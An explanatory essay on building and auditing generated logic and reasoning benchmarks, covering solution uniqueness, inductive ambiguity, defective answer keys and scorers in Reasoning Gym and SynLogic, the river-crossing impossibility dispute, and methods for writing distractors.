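They attributed none of the failures to clues that really allowed two grids, so it is very unlikely that most of the puzzles missing from Usmanova and colleagues' 35 were faulty.

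The two ambiguous cases are real defects in the text, though, and a uniqueness check on the hidden structure can't catch them. ZebraLogic's list of attributes includes both "Animal" and "Pet". A generator can avoid this ambiguity by never using the same value for two attributes in one puzzle.

In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) also assume that ZebraLogic's puzzles are sound. They train models to translate puzzles into logic and reduce the reward when the translation doesn't have exactly one solution. That's reasonable if a solver has already checked the puzzles, but otherwise it could penalize a model for translating an ambiguous puzzle correctly.

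Unchecked puzzles often have more than one solution. Usmanova and colleagues also wrote a small set by hand, and an automatic check showed that two of their original puzzles had two solutions each. They describe the check as running their program on the stored solution and confirming that no alternatives remain. Taken literally, this would pass any puzzle, since a filled-in grid has no open cells. The check has to search for a *different* solution that satisfies the clues.

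### One solution or one answer

An item can have exactly one right answer even if its conditions allow several solutions. Without clue B, the small puzzle has two solutions, because Peter and Eric can swap houses. The question "What does Arnold drink?" still works, since the answer is tea in both solutions, but "Who drinks the milk?" has two right answers, Peter and Eric.

Ali and colleagues therefore use different checks for different benchmarks. For ZebraLogic, where the model must fill in the whole grid, they require a single solution. For AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, they require only that exactly one option be correct. Sileo and colleagues' generator, in which objects move around a grid, similarly keeps a question if the conditions determine its answer, even if they leave other details undetermined.

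If only the answer to the question has to be unique, and not the solution to the whole puzzle, the builder can use fewer clues. The model then has to work out what holds in every case the clues allow. But the builder has to repeat the check for every question about the same puzzle, because the result depends on the question as well as the clues.

The wording of the question matters too. Suppose the puzzle without clue B comes with these options:

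- Arnold drinks tea.
- Peter drinks water.
- Eric drinks water.
- Peter lives in house 1.

If the question is which statement *must* be true, only the first is right. If the question is which statement *could* be true, the first three are all right, because Peter drinks water in one solution and Eric drinks it in the other.

A solver can test each option. For a "must be true" question, the program adds the negation of the option to the conditions, and the option is right if no solution remains. For a "could be true" question, it adds the option itself, and the option is right if at least one solution remains. The program should keep the item only if exactly one option passes.

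### Two rules for the same examples

It is harder to make sure that an inductive item has only one right answer. Suppose the task is to find the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 8. Doubling gives 16. But the formula n² − n + 2, where n is the position in the sequence, also fits all three numbers and gives 14 next. If the options include both 14 and 16, the item has two defensible answers.

In fact, any number can come next. The formula

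2ⁿ + a(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

gives 2, 4 and 8 for every value of a, because the added part is zero at the first three positions. At the fourth position it gives 16 + 6a, which can be anything. Showing more terms doesn't solve this, since one can always add more factors. A builder who wants a single right answer has to restrict the rules.

Sileo and colleagues do this in their generator of number sequences. Its rules come from a bounded language that allows only the position, earlier terms, constants and arithmetic operations, up to a limited complexity. The program searches these rules and selects the simplest one that fits the visible terms, provided that no other fitting rule is equally simple. In such a language, "twice the previous term" needs one operation, while the rival rule that leads to 14, "the previous term plus 2(n − 1)", needs three. Doubling is therefore the simpler rule, and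 the key is 16.

A builder who copies this method has to decide when two rules count as different. "The previous term plus itself" is as short as "twice the previous term", but the two always give the same answer, so the tie is harmless. It makes sense to compare the rules' answers instead of their formulas.

The program can also choose examples that rule out the rivals. Another of Sileo and colleagues' generators asks for a short program that turns certain inputs into certain outputs. It looks for simpler programs that fit the examples so far and adds an example on which they fail. For the sequence, showing 16 as a fourth term would eliminate n² − n + 2. (It wouldn't eliminate everything. If one joins points on a circle with straight lines, the largest possible number of regions inside it is 2, 4, 8 and 16 for two, three, four and five points, but 31 for six.)

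The main objection to all this is that what counts as simplest depends on the language. Here are two small languages and the only rule in each that fits 2, 4, 8:

| Form of the rule | Only rule that fits | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| Next term = a × previous term + b | a = 2, b = 0 | 16 |
| nth term = an² + bn + c | a = 1, b = −1, c = 2 | 14 |

Both languages pass a uniqueness check but give different answer keys. A model that hasn't seen the language has to guess which kinds of rules the builder had in mind. The guess is easy in this case because most people and most language models would choose doubling. For less familiar rules, a model could lose points for reasoning correctly in another language.

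The most direct remedy is to describe the rule language in the item. If the text says that each term is a fixed multiple of the previous term plus a fixed number, 16 is the only right answer. The model still has to find the two numbers, but it no longer has to work out what kind of rule to look for, so the item tests less induction. A builder who wants to test that as well can use a stricter filter, keeping an item only when every rule in the language that fits the examples gives the same answer. The answer then depends less on a measure of simplicity, but it still depends on the language, and the filter will reject many short sequences.

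Sometimes an item doesn't say what language the answer is in and leaves the model to assume it. Sileo and colleagues point out that Reasoning Gym has a task in which the model has to decode a text whose letters have all moved the same number of places through the alphabet. The item doesn't give the number, so every shift produces a possible answer, and the model can identify the right one only by expecting English text. This works well for a long sentence, but a single word can be ambiguous. For example, moving every letter of "cheer" seven places forward gives "jolly", so a coded word that decodes to one of them also decodes to the other with a different shift.

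### Options that coincide

Adding distractors can give an item a second right answer. In the running example, a natural distractor is the result of leaving out the reversal. For 7 this gives 17, while the key is 71. But for 15 it gives 33, which is the same when reversed, so the distractor matches the key.

If the starting numbers run from 1 to 48, this happens for eight of them: 4, 15, 26, 37 and 48, which were already a problem in the range 4 to 48, and 1, 2 and 3, which give single digits.

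Two distractors can also coincide with each other:

| Starting number | Key | Reversal left out | Doubling left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71 | 17 | 01, or 1 |
| 9 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 15 | 33 | 33 | 81 |

For 9, the item still has only one right answer, but the repeated option helps a guesser. Anyone who knows that exactly one option is right can rule out both copies of 21. With four options, that leaves two, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

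A program can catch these cases in three steps.

The program should convert every option to a standard form before comparing them, because options with different text can have the same value, as "01" and "1" do, or "0.5" and "1/2". For sets, the comparison should ignore the order of the elements. For statements in logic, a solver can check whether any situation makes one true and the other false. No situation does this for "No artist is a baker" and "No baker is an artist", so they count as the same option.

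The program has to compare each distractor with the key and with every other distractor. When it finds a match, it can replace the distractor or discard the item. Discarding makes sense when skipping the reversal step still gives the key. However, this removes 11, 33, 55, 77 and 99 from the possible keys, so the builder has to recount the answers afterwards.

The program has to run every distractor through the question's conditions and confirm that it fails, because two options can have different values and both be right. Suppose the question is which starting number gives a result above 70 after doubling, adding 3 and reversing the digits. The stored key is 7, which gives 14, then 17, then 71. One distractor is 12, which gives 24, then 27, then 72, so it is also right. A check that only compares the options' values would miss this, since 7 and 12 are different.

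For inductive items, this last test means checking whether any rule in the bounded language that fits the examples produces a distractor. For the sequence 2, 4, 8, the program would remove 14 from the options if the language includes n² − n + 2. This is an advantage of multiple choice, because rival rules can fit the examples as long as their answers are not among the options. In free response, a model that answers 14 would still lose the point.

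### Accepting any valid answer

Some problems, such as finding a route or a plan, have many right answers. The builder can either change the problem until only one answer is right or write a scorer that accepts every right answer.

Requiring exactly one right answer makes scoring simple, since the scorer only has to compare the reply with the key. It also allows multiple-choice questions. But checking that each problem has only one solution takes solver time, and the requirement changes the sample, because such problems may be unusual among problems of their kind.

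Stating that an item has only one solution also gives the model extra information, which it can use to reject any reading or partial solution that would allow two. Skaisgiris and colleagues' system uses this information explicitly when it asks the language model to revise a translation that has several solutions. With gpt-oss-20b, the system's feedback raised the share of ZebraLogic puzzles solved from 69.4% to 84.7%, though only part of that gain may come from using uniqueness, because the system also gave feedback on missing clues and contradictions. Using uniqueness this way is legitimate if the item promises a single solution, but it is a different skill from deducing the answer from the clues.

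A builder can also force a single answer by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as asking for the shortest plan and, among equally short plans, the one that comes first alphabetically. Sileo and colleagues use fixed conventions like this to choose the answers that models see in training, which avoids teaching a model several incompatible ways to continue. But they accept any valid answer when they score a model's replies.

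In a test, a tie-breaking rule adds a second task to the item, so a model that finds a valid plan can still fail because it sorted the plans incorrectly. If the prompt doesn't state the rule, the model can match the answer key only by luck.

If a generator doesn't check that its puzzles have only one solution, a scorer that accepts any valid answer can also make up for it. Sileo and colleagues found ten generators in SynLogic, another collection of logic puzzles, that produce a valid solution without checking that it's the only one. They didn't count this as a major defect because a scorer can accept the other solutions, although some scorers in other collections reject them.

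Extra valid answers make an item easier to guess. A builder who accepts them all should count the solutions where possible and store the number with the item. Otherwise, a model may seem to do better on some kinds of problems only because those problems have more right answers.

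## Checking the stored answers and the scorer

A program that computes its answers can still store wrong ones. Sileo and colleagues' audit, which confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, also found them in nine of SynLogic's generators. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that every generated item goes through automated checks for correctness and solvability. But one of the faulty generators returns a ready-made solution for its default four-by-four grid without calling its own function for checking placements. The puzzle requires stars to be placed so that no two touch, even diagonally, but the stars in the solution's third and fourth rows do touch.

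The audit searched for defects in two ways. GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 read the source code along with sample prompts, answer keys and scorers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered items at the two easiest settings with its reasoning switched off. Sileo and colleagues chose easy items because errors in them are easy to recognize. Whenever Haiku got less than full credit, a stronger Claude model and then a person examined the case. Sileo and colleagues reproduced each confirmed failure by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and wrote a test for it.

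Their criteria were conservative. A defect had to affect the default settings. The key had to be wrong, incomplete or unsupported by the text, or the text had to describe a different problem from the one the program solved, or the scorer had to accept wrong answers. Besides puzzles that merely had other valid solutions, they left out a fault in an optional mode of one SynLogic task, which treats "at least one person lies" as the opposite of "at least one person tells the truth". (Both are true if one person lies and another doesn't.)

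Sileo and colleagues warn against using the counts to rank the collections. They applied the same procedure to their own 50 generators throughout development and corrected them until the final reviews found nothing more. They audited the other collections only after release, and were neither independent nor blinded. The counts also don't show what share of items are wrong, because some defects affect nearly every item in a task and others only a few.

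### Four defects step by step

Futoshiki is a puzzle in which each number appears once in every row and column, and inequality signs between some neighboring cells show which number is larger. SynLogic's generator fills in a valid grid and then picks each sign at random, without looking at the two numbers beside it. Each sign therefore has a one-half chance of being wrong. With the default four signs, the stored grid satisfies all of them with probability

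(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

or 6.25%. In the other 15 cases out of 16, a model that obeys the signs can't arrive at the stored grid. The repair is to compare the two numbers and print the sign that is true of them.

In one Reasoning Gym task, a model must answer true or false to whether a simulation called the Game of Life halts. The scorer converts the reply and the stored answer to Python truth values before comparing them. Python treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "False", so any non-empty reply gets full credit, even if it is wrong or irrelevant.

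SynLogic's task with custom arithmetic operations evaluates chains of exponents from left to right. The convention is right to left, so 2 ** 3 ** 2 means 2⁹, or 512, but the program computes 8² and stores 64.

Another SynLogic task describes a collection of objects and then changes it. When new objects replace old ones, the text gives only their size and material, but the program also draws a color, a smell and an origin for each, and may then ask about these attributes. If the text mentions only "a small wooden object", a reader can't tell its color, so the right answer is "unknown", but the stored answer is the color the program drew.

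### A test for each stage

It helps to sort defects by the stage at which they arise, because each stage needs its own test:

| Stage | Example from the audit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Random futoshiki signs | Check the stored solution against every condition in the item |
| Rendering | Properties missing from the text | Compute the answer again from the text alone |
| Key | Exponents evaluated left to right | Compute the key by a different method |
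| Scorer | Full credit for any non-empty reply | Score replies that the builder already knows to be right, wrong or malformed |

The boundaries between kinds of error are partly a matter of choice. Reasoning Gym has a task that prints the square of negative two as −2², which conventionally means −4, and stores 4 as the answer. This could be classed as an error in the question, which lacks parentheses, or in the stored answer.

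The conditions to check during generation include any that the question text states in passing. One Reasoning Gym task gives all but one of the angles of a "convex" polygon and asks for the last, but the generator checks only that the missing angle is positive. If three angles of a quadrilateral are 40°, 50° and 60°, the fourth is 210°, which is impossible in a convex polygon.

Checking one random futoshiki item has a 15/16 chance of exposing the random signs. Finding rarer defects requires checking more items. If a defect affects a share p of items, a random sample of n items misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, a sample of 300 items misses it about 5% of the time. Reasoning Gym's task about time intervals goes wrong only for certain date formats, so generating a few items for every format, operation and sentence template is more efficient than continuing to sample at random.

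Testing the rendering requires a second program that reads the finished text. For the item about 7, it would extract the starting number and the three steps from "Start with 7. Double it, add 3, reverse the digits", carry them out and compare the result with 71. If the renderer had dropped "add 3", the second program would get 41. The second program should share no code with the generator, or it may repeat the generator's mistakes.

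Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling the Scaling Logic* how much a check on the hidden structure can miss. They had AI agents write new kinds of logic problems, each with a generator and a scorer. Several independently written solvers read the hidden structure and agreed on the answer for 93 of 100 kinds. Five agents then tried to solve the problems from the text alone, using a Python interpreter, and at least three of the five matched the agreed answer for only 55 kinds. Of 44 rejected kinds they examined for causes, 22 had programming bugs, 19 were unsolvable or had other logical gaps, and three were ambiguous. Some of the rejected problems may have been too hard for the agents, since Liu, Wu and colleagues report that rejected kinds tended to be harder.

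A second program also can't catch an assumption that both programmers share. Sileo and colleagues found cases in their collection where Python's arithmetic differed from ordinary mathematical notation. For example, Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while most schoolchildren would round it to 3. Their prompts now include a cue when the two conventions give different answers.

The best check on a fast method of computing the answer key is often a slow one that tries every possibility. SynLogic's Minesweeper task asks for all the hidden cells that must contain mines. Its program marks a numbered cell's hidden neighbors as mines only when there are as many of them as mines left to find around that cell. Suppose that, according to one number, cells A and B contain one mine between them, and according to another, A, B and C contain two. Neither number alone is enough for the program to mark anything, but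 C must be a mine. A brute-force check would try all eight ways to fill the three cells and find that only two fit, both with a mine at C.

Reasoning Gym's checker for syllogisms could have had a similar test. It accepts invalid arguments of the form "All cats are mammals; all dogs are mammals; so all dogs are cats". With three categories, there are eight kinds of thing (a cat that is a mammal but not a dog, and so on), and the truth of each premise and conclusion depends only on which kinds exist. A program can therefore test any syllogism by checking all 2⁸ = 256 cases.

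The builder should also work out some keys by hand, choosing cases where a likely mistake would change the answer. The chain 2 ** 2 ** 2 can't test the order of exponents because both orders give 16. Similarly, −2³ is −8 with or without parentheses around the −2, and the starting number 15 can't show whether the reversal step is missing because it leads to 33, which is the same reversed.

### Testing the scorer

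The scorer needs its own set of replies with verdicts fixed in advance. For the key 71, a small set might be:

| Reply | Correct verdict | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | Right | The scorer rejects its own key |
| The answer is 71. | Right | It accepts only a bare number |
| 17 | Wrong | It ignores the order of the digits |
| 710 | Wrong | It looks for "71" anywhere in the reply |
| 71 or 17 | Wrong | It takes the first number it finds |
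| banana | Wrong | It credits any text |
| (empty) | Wrong | It crashes or gives credit by default |

If the prompt requires a bare number, the scorer should mark the second reply wrong, and the builder has to decide this before seeing any model's results. Testing the scorer on well-formed wrong answers matters as much as testing it on nonsense. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes scorers that check a reply's form but not its content, so a well-formatted made-up answer can score as high as a correct one.

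Sileo and colleagues run some of these tests automatically on every generator. The stored key must get full credit, answers taken from other items must not always get credit, and malformed or empty replies must not crash the scorer. These tests would have caught the fault in the Game of Life scorer, but Sileo and colleagues stress that they check only the basic connections between the programs.

One of Reasoning Gym's integration tasks passes the most obvious test, that the scorer accepts the stored answer, even when that answer is an unsolved problem. The scorer differentiates the reply and compares the result with the function the model had to integrate. Because of a bug, the program sometimes fails to work out the integral and stores the unevaluated integral as the answer. Differentiating that gives back the original function, so the scorer accepts it. A model that copied out the problem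 with an integral sign in front could also pass, if the scorer could parse its notation.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for certifying the scorers of agent benchmarks. The scorer must accept a reference solution, distinguish between good and bad attempts, and give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. People examine every verdict that contradicts the intended one. The procedure also tests the test set, by deleting one check from the scorer and seeing whether any verdict changes. Suppose a scorer for route puzzles checks that the route visits every point once and uses only existing arrows. If the builder deletes the arrow check and no verdict changes, the test set needs a route that uses a missing arrow.

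Expert review alone doesn't guarantee a sound scorer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, and flagged 61.1% because their tests could reject valid solutions. A 500-task set drawn from the tasks that passed still had 26 whose tests accepted wrong solutions.

Scoring mistakes can also change the ranking of models. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of mathematical problems with images, compared a scorer based on text patterns with about 340 replies read by hand. The scorer had penalized differently trained models by different amounts, and some models with terse answers had lost 19 to 30 percentage points. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) requires that a pattern-based scorer be able to read at least 95% of replies, and that every repair come with a test that fails when the old bug is present. The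 95% threshold is rough, because one model's score may be badly wrong if the unreadable replies all come from that model, so a builder should count unreadable replies separately for each model.

### Items with no solution

An impossible item counts against every model unless the scorer accepts "no solution" as an answer. The best-known case is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and the paper took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

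In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on the bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The original experiments set k to 2 for two or three pairs and to 3 for more, and they included puzzles with six or more pairs.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat, so the benchmark had counted impossible items as failures of reasoning. This is correct, and the limit was already known. *LLM+AL* (2025) cites a 1998 remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that in the related puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, a three-seat boat can get five of each across but not six.

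Lawsen relies on a proof by Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, about missionaries and cannibals, where the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. The proof carries over if the agents are treated as missionaries and the actors as cannibals. On a bank with at least one agent, every actor needs their own agent present, so the actors can't outnumber the agents. Any safe crossing for six pairs would therefore also be a safe crossing for six missionaries and six cannibals, which Efimova proved impossible.

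In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They explain that six pairs need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem, but they don't say outright that the earlier items were impossible. They maintain that their main finding stands because most of the collapse already occurs at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable in only 11 moves.

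The impossible items give no evidence about reasoning, and a graph that includes them exaggerates the range over which models failed. But Lawsen's objection doesn't explain the failures at three pairs. Lawsen also writes that models got zero for correctly recognizing impossible problems, but quotes no river-crossing replies in which they did so. The Decoder reported that Lawsen's comment, much of which Claude Opus wrote, was a joke, but that doesn't affect the proof.

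The two sides also disagreed about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, which is solvable but whose solution may be too long to fit into a reply. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could use. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they point out that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, whose solutions take fewer than 3,000 tokens by the same estimate. Lawsen concedes that this is far below the limit and suggests that models stop before they have to.

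A search would have found the impossible crossings before anyone tested a model on them. Each of the 2N people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2^(2N + 1) arrangements, as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates. For six pairs that is 8,192, which a computer can search almost instantly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes a later dataset whose builders checked which sizes were solvable and chose the number of seats accordingly.

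Builders sometimes use models in place of such a search. Liu, Fan and colleagues set SynLogic's maximum difficulty at the highest level where one of two strong models could solve items at least once in ten attempts. This excludes levels where every item is impossible, but a level that passes can still contain some impossible items. It also excludes sound items that are too hard for those models, which may be the most useful ones in a benchmark. A solver avoids both problems when it can finish the search. If it runs out of time, the builder still doesn't know whether the item is solvable and should leave it out.

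Impossible items can also be useful if the builder includes them on purpose. Sileo and colleagues' equation generator produces some systems with no solution and some with infinitely many. The prompt must then allow those answers, and the scorer must accept them.

### When strong models disagree with the key

If several strong models give 512 where the key is 64, the builder should check the item. Such a disagreement is better evidence of a wrong key when the models rarely miss items whose keys are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong and a model disagrees with all 20. If it solves 99% of the other 980 items, it also disagrees with about 10 correct keys, so two-thirds of the flagged items have wrong keys. If it solves only 60%, it also disagrees with 392 correct keys, and only about 5% of the flagged items have wrong keys. This is a good reason to run the check on the easiest settings,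 as Sileo and colleagues did.

These papers never treated a model's judgment as the truth, and *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark about understanding people from long conversations, illustrates why. It used a second model to review all 1,533 entries. The first instructions to this reviewer were faulty, and correcting them removed about 600 serious complaints. When people read a sample of the written explanations, they confirmed defects in 34 of the 40 that the reviewer had flagged and found none in 50 that it had passed. That's a good result, but finding no defects in 50 is still compatible with a defect rate of up to about 6% among the passed explanations.

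A model's answer can also match the key when the key is wrong. One SynLogic task treats as true the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. It generally isn't visible to the naked eye, but a model that has learned the same myth would agree with the key. A reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the generator, so it is safer to use reviewers from different model families.

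Looking only at disagreements also misses scorers that are too generous. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures, and acknowledges that this can't reveal wrong attempts marked as successes. Haiku's answers in Sileo and colleagues' audit couldn't reveal such errors either, because replies with full credit were never flagged. Finding the Game of Life bug required reading the code or deliberately submitting a wrong answer. A builder who uses models as reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the replies that got full credit.

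If the builder confirms a defect, they should fix the generator or the scorer, then regenerate the items and rescore every model. Changing the keys to match the models' majority answer would reward agreement with that majority, even when it is wrong. Deleting every disputed item without reading it would also remove the sound items that are hardest for strong models.

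## Writing the wrong options

Once the key and the scorer have been checked, a free-response item is finished, but a multiple-choice item still needs distractors. These can determine whether a mistake leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the distractors for the item about 7 are 38, 52 and 96. A model that doesn't reverse the digits gets 17. Because 17 isn't an option, the model can detect the mistake and try again. If 17 is an option, the model picks it and gets the item wrong.

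There are four common ways to make distractors:

| Method | Examples for the key 71 | Plausibility | What a wrong choice reveals | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 38, 52, 96 | Low | Almost nothing | Models that make mistakes get a warning |
| Near-miss changes | 72, 61, 17 | High at a glance | Which feature the model overlooked | The options together may point to the key |
| Error-based computation | 17, 41, 2 | High if models really make those mistakes | Which mistake the model probably made | Different mistakes may give the same value |
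| Written by a language model | Anything | Varies | Little, unless the writer also records the mistake | Some "wrong" options are right |

Random wrong options are the easiest to produce and usually the worst. If the correct answer is 71, there are 89 other two-digit numbers, so three random ones include any particular wrong answer only about 3% of the time.

### Computing what a mistake would give

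For an error-based distractor, the program carries out the steps with one specific mistake:

| Mistake | Values along the way | Option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 14, 17, 71 | 71 |
| No reversal | 7, 14, 17 | 17 |
| No addition | 7, 14, 41 | 41 |
| Addition before doubling | 7, 10, 20, 02 | 2 |

A model that picks 41 probably doubled 7 and reversed the 14 without adding 3. A model that picks 2 probably carried out every step but in the wrong order. The option 17 is harder to interpret because a model could reach it either by leaving out the reversal or by reversing first, which leaves the single digit 7 unchanged. Starting with 12 separates the two mistakes, since leaving out the reversal gives 27 and reversing first gives 45.

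A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a particular mistake, since a model that guesses will sometimes pick the same option. But over 300 wrong answers, guesses would be spread about evenly across the three options, each produced by a different mistake. If a model picks the option produced by skipping the reversal in 200 of its 300 wrong answers, it very likely has trouble with reversing.

The last row of the table also needs a convention. Reversing 20 gives 02 as a string of digits and 2 as a number. A model that adds before doubling might arrive at either, and if its version isn't in the list, it gets the same warning as with random values. The item should therefore say something like "drop any zero at the front", and the program should follow the same rule when it computes the options. The correct steps never produce such a zero, so a builder who looks only at the keys will miss the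 problem. It affects nine of the 45 starting numbers. (Even with the convention, 2 is the only option with one digit, which may help a guesser.)

The builder also has to choose which mistakes to compute, and education researchers have collected many. In the 1970s, the BUGGY project described children's systematic errors as small changes to a correct procedure. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turned 101 documented mistakes into programs. Each mistake has one program that generates problems, one that solves them correctly, one that solves them with the mistake, and a set of tests. For example, the right answer to 29 − 28 + 12 is 13, but a student who thinks addition comes before subtraction computes 29 − 40 and gets −11. The right answer to 408 − 384 is 24, but a student who borrows without reducing the next digit gets 124.

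Chen and colleagues wrote these programs to study whether language models can predict students' answers, but their wrong answers could also be used as distractors. The mistake has to change the answer to the problem, as the example of the missing reversal with the starting number 15 showed. For the borrowing mistake, their program chooses the numbers digit by digit so that the student has to borrow.

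Language models may not make the same mistakes as schoolchildren. To find out which mistakes models make, a builder can give several of them some of the items without options and count how often each wrong answer appears. For example, an item might add 3 to 14 and then reverse the digits, which gives 71. If 44 is a common wrong answer, some models are probably reversing before they add (14, 41, 44), and 44 belongs among the options.

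### Changing one feature of the key

Near-miss distractors are less useful for short numerical answers. If the correct answer is 71, then 72 looks similar, but no obvious mistake leads to it. Near misses work better when the answer has many parts, such as a path or a picture, because the model then has to check every part.

*TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) contains 6,000 visual puzzles, each with five pictures of possible solutions in random order. A program makes the four distractors by changing the correct picture so that each breaks exactly one condition. It goes through the kinds of violation in a fixed order, so that a puzzle's distractors cover different kinds.

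In the maze puzzles, the solution is a path from the start to the exit. Some mazes have several layers, with portals where the path can cross from one to another. A wrong path does one of these things:

- It goes through a wall.
- It changes layers where there is no portal.
- It has a gap.
- It ends at the wrong exit.

In the matrix puzzles, the model is given a three-by-three grid of tiles with the last one missing and has to choose the tile that continues the pattern. A wrong tile has the wrong shape, color, rotation or number of shapes.

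Medeiros gives two reasons for the design. The distractors resemble correct solutions, so a model can't rule them out with a superficial check. They also help diagnose errors. If a model often accepts paths through walls but never paths with gaps, it probably checks that the path is continuous without checking the walls. Both reasons are sensible, but the paper has no results from models, so they are untested. The first also applies only to each distractor on its own, because distractors that each differ from the key in one way can together reveal it.

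A builder who copies the design should check which violations are possible and which are missing. The tiles in the matrix puzzles also vary in size, but no distractor has the wrong size, so a model could ignore size without losing a point. The easy mazes have one layer and no portals, so they can't have a path that changes layers in the wrong place. Changing a tile's rotation may have no visible effect, since a circle looks the same at every angle.

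Two of the ten tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether two networks have the same structure. The only violation listed for these is the opposite answer. If all four distractors show that answer, the key can be picked out as the only different option. A yes-or-no item should have two options, and its chance level is 50%, not the 20% that Medeiros gives for five options.

### Wrong conclusions in logical items

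In logical items, a builder can again start from specific mistakes. Here is the RuleTaker example with one more fact, about Ann:

> Bob is big. Bob is round. Ann is green. Big people are rough. All rough people are green. Young and round people are kind.

The question is which statement must be true:

| Option | How a model might arrive at it |
|---|---|
| Bob is green | Correct: he is big, so he is rough, so he is green |
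| Bob is kind | It drops the condition that Bob has to be young |
| Ann is rough | It reverses "All rough people are green" |
| Bob is not green | It negates the correct conclusion |

Dropping a whole premise has a different effect from dropping a condition inside a rule, as the second row does. In ordinary logic, anything that follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them, so overlooking a premise can make a model miss a conclusion but not reach a false one. A model that overlooks "Bob is big" can no longer prove that Bob is green, so its natural answer is "unknown". The distractor for a dropped premise should therefore be an option such as "It cannot be determined whether Bob is green".

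Under the closed-world assumption, where unproved statements count as false, a model that overlooks "Bob is big" can't prove that Bob is green, so it concludes that he is not. A model that wrongly negates the conclusion would choose the same option, so the choice doesn't show which mistake the model made.

A program can also combine simple statements into options whose truth it knows in advance. *LogiHard*, a method that Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, turns the four options of an existing question into statements I to IV. If II is correct, the program can write true options such as "Only II is true", "I or II is true" and "III is false", and false ones such as "Only III is true", "I or III is true" and "II is false". For an ordinary multiple-choice item, a builder would use one true option and make the rest false. Liu, Weng and colleagues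 allow several right options and require the model to find them all. Accuracy fell from 31.2% on items with one right option to 12.4% on items with two or more.

Their method requires only that the wrong statements don't follow from the text, but then treats them as false, which is an easy mistake to repeat. "Bob is kind" doesn't follow from the text above, but Bob may still be kind, so the option "It is false that Bob is kind" isn't safely correct. The option "It does not follow that Bob is kind" would be correct.

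### Distracting premises

The rule about young and round people is a distracting premise, because proving that Bob is green doesn't require it. "Bob is kind" is a distractor, the wrong option that a model picks if it misuses that rule. The terms are easy to mix up, especially since *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls its distracting premises "distractor rules".

Their generator writes rules about the properties of things, such as foods or animals, and the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. It adds distracting premises in two ways:

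- It copies an existing rule and replaces one property with a new one. "All rough people are green" might become "All tall people are green".
- It picks an existing property and writes a new rule that connects it with one to four new properties, such as "Green people are funny or shy".

The added premises must not change the answer, because the program has already stored it. If the program added "All round people are young" to the example about Bob, he would be young and round, and therefore kind, so the item would have two right options.

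Using new properties usually prevents this. The rule "All tall people are green" holds automatically if nobody is tall, so it can't force any conclusion about the original properties. But the second method can also produce statements that something exists, such as "Some funny person is green". This means at least one person is green, which might change the answer to an item that asks whether anyone is green.

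So the generator has to check the answer again after adding the premises. In Zheng and colleagues' check, a language model turns the formulas into English, a model translates the English back into formulas, and a theorem prover works out the answer from the translated formulas. The program keeps the item only if this answer matches the key.

Their formal definition is stricter than necessary because it requires that a distracting premise not change the status of *any* conclusion. Taken literally, this excludes nearly every useful premise, since adding "All tall people are green" changes that statement itself from unknown to true. The definition only needs to require that the premise not change the status of the conclusion in the item.

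As the number of distracting premises rose from 0 to 20, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 76.7% to 50.4%, while that of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%. To test whether the extra length was responsible, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler to the items without distracting premises. Qwen3-32B still got 75.7% right, so length alone explains very little of its drop. But the filler consisted of the words "Unimportant Content", which are easy to ignore. Rules about unrelated properties would have been a better control, because they would have shown whether the shared properties confuse the model or whether it just struggles with having more rules to read.

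### Options written by a language model

A builder can also ask a language model for wrong options. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) studied how DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 do this. They used 429 school mathematics questions, each with three distractors written by people, and asked the models for three of their own.

In a sample of 240 reasoning traces, the models mostly followed the method that textbooks on test design recommend. DeepSeek solved the problem first in 92.5% of its traces and GLM in 97.8%. In about three-quarters of those, the model then introduced an error at a specific step. Changes to how the answer looked, such as flipping its sign, appeared in about 3% of cases. However, the study left out questions without a documented error, so its sample favored error-based distractors.

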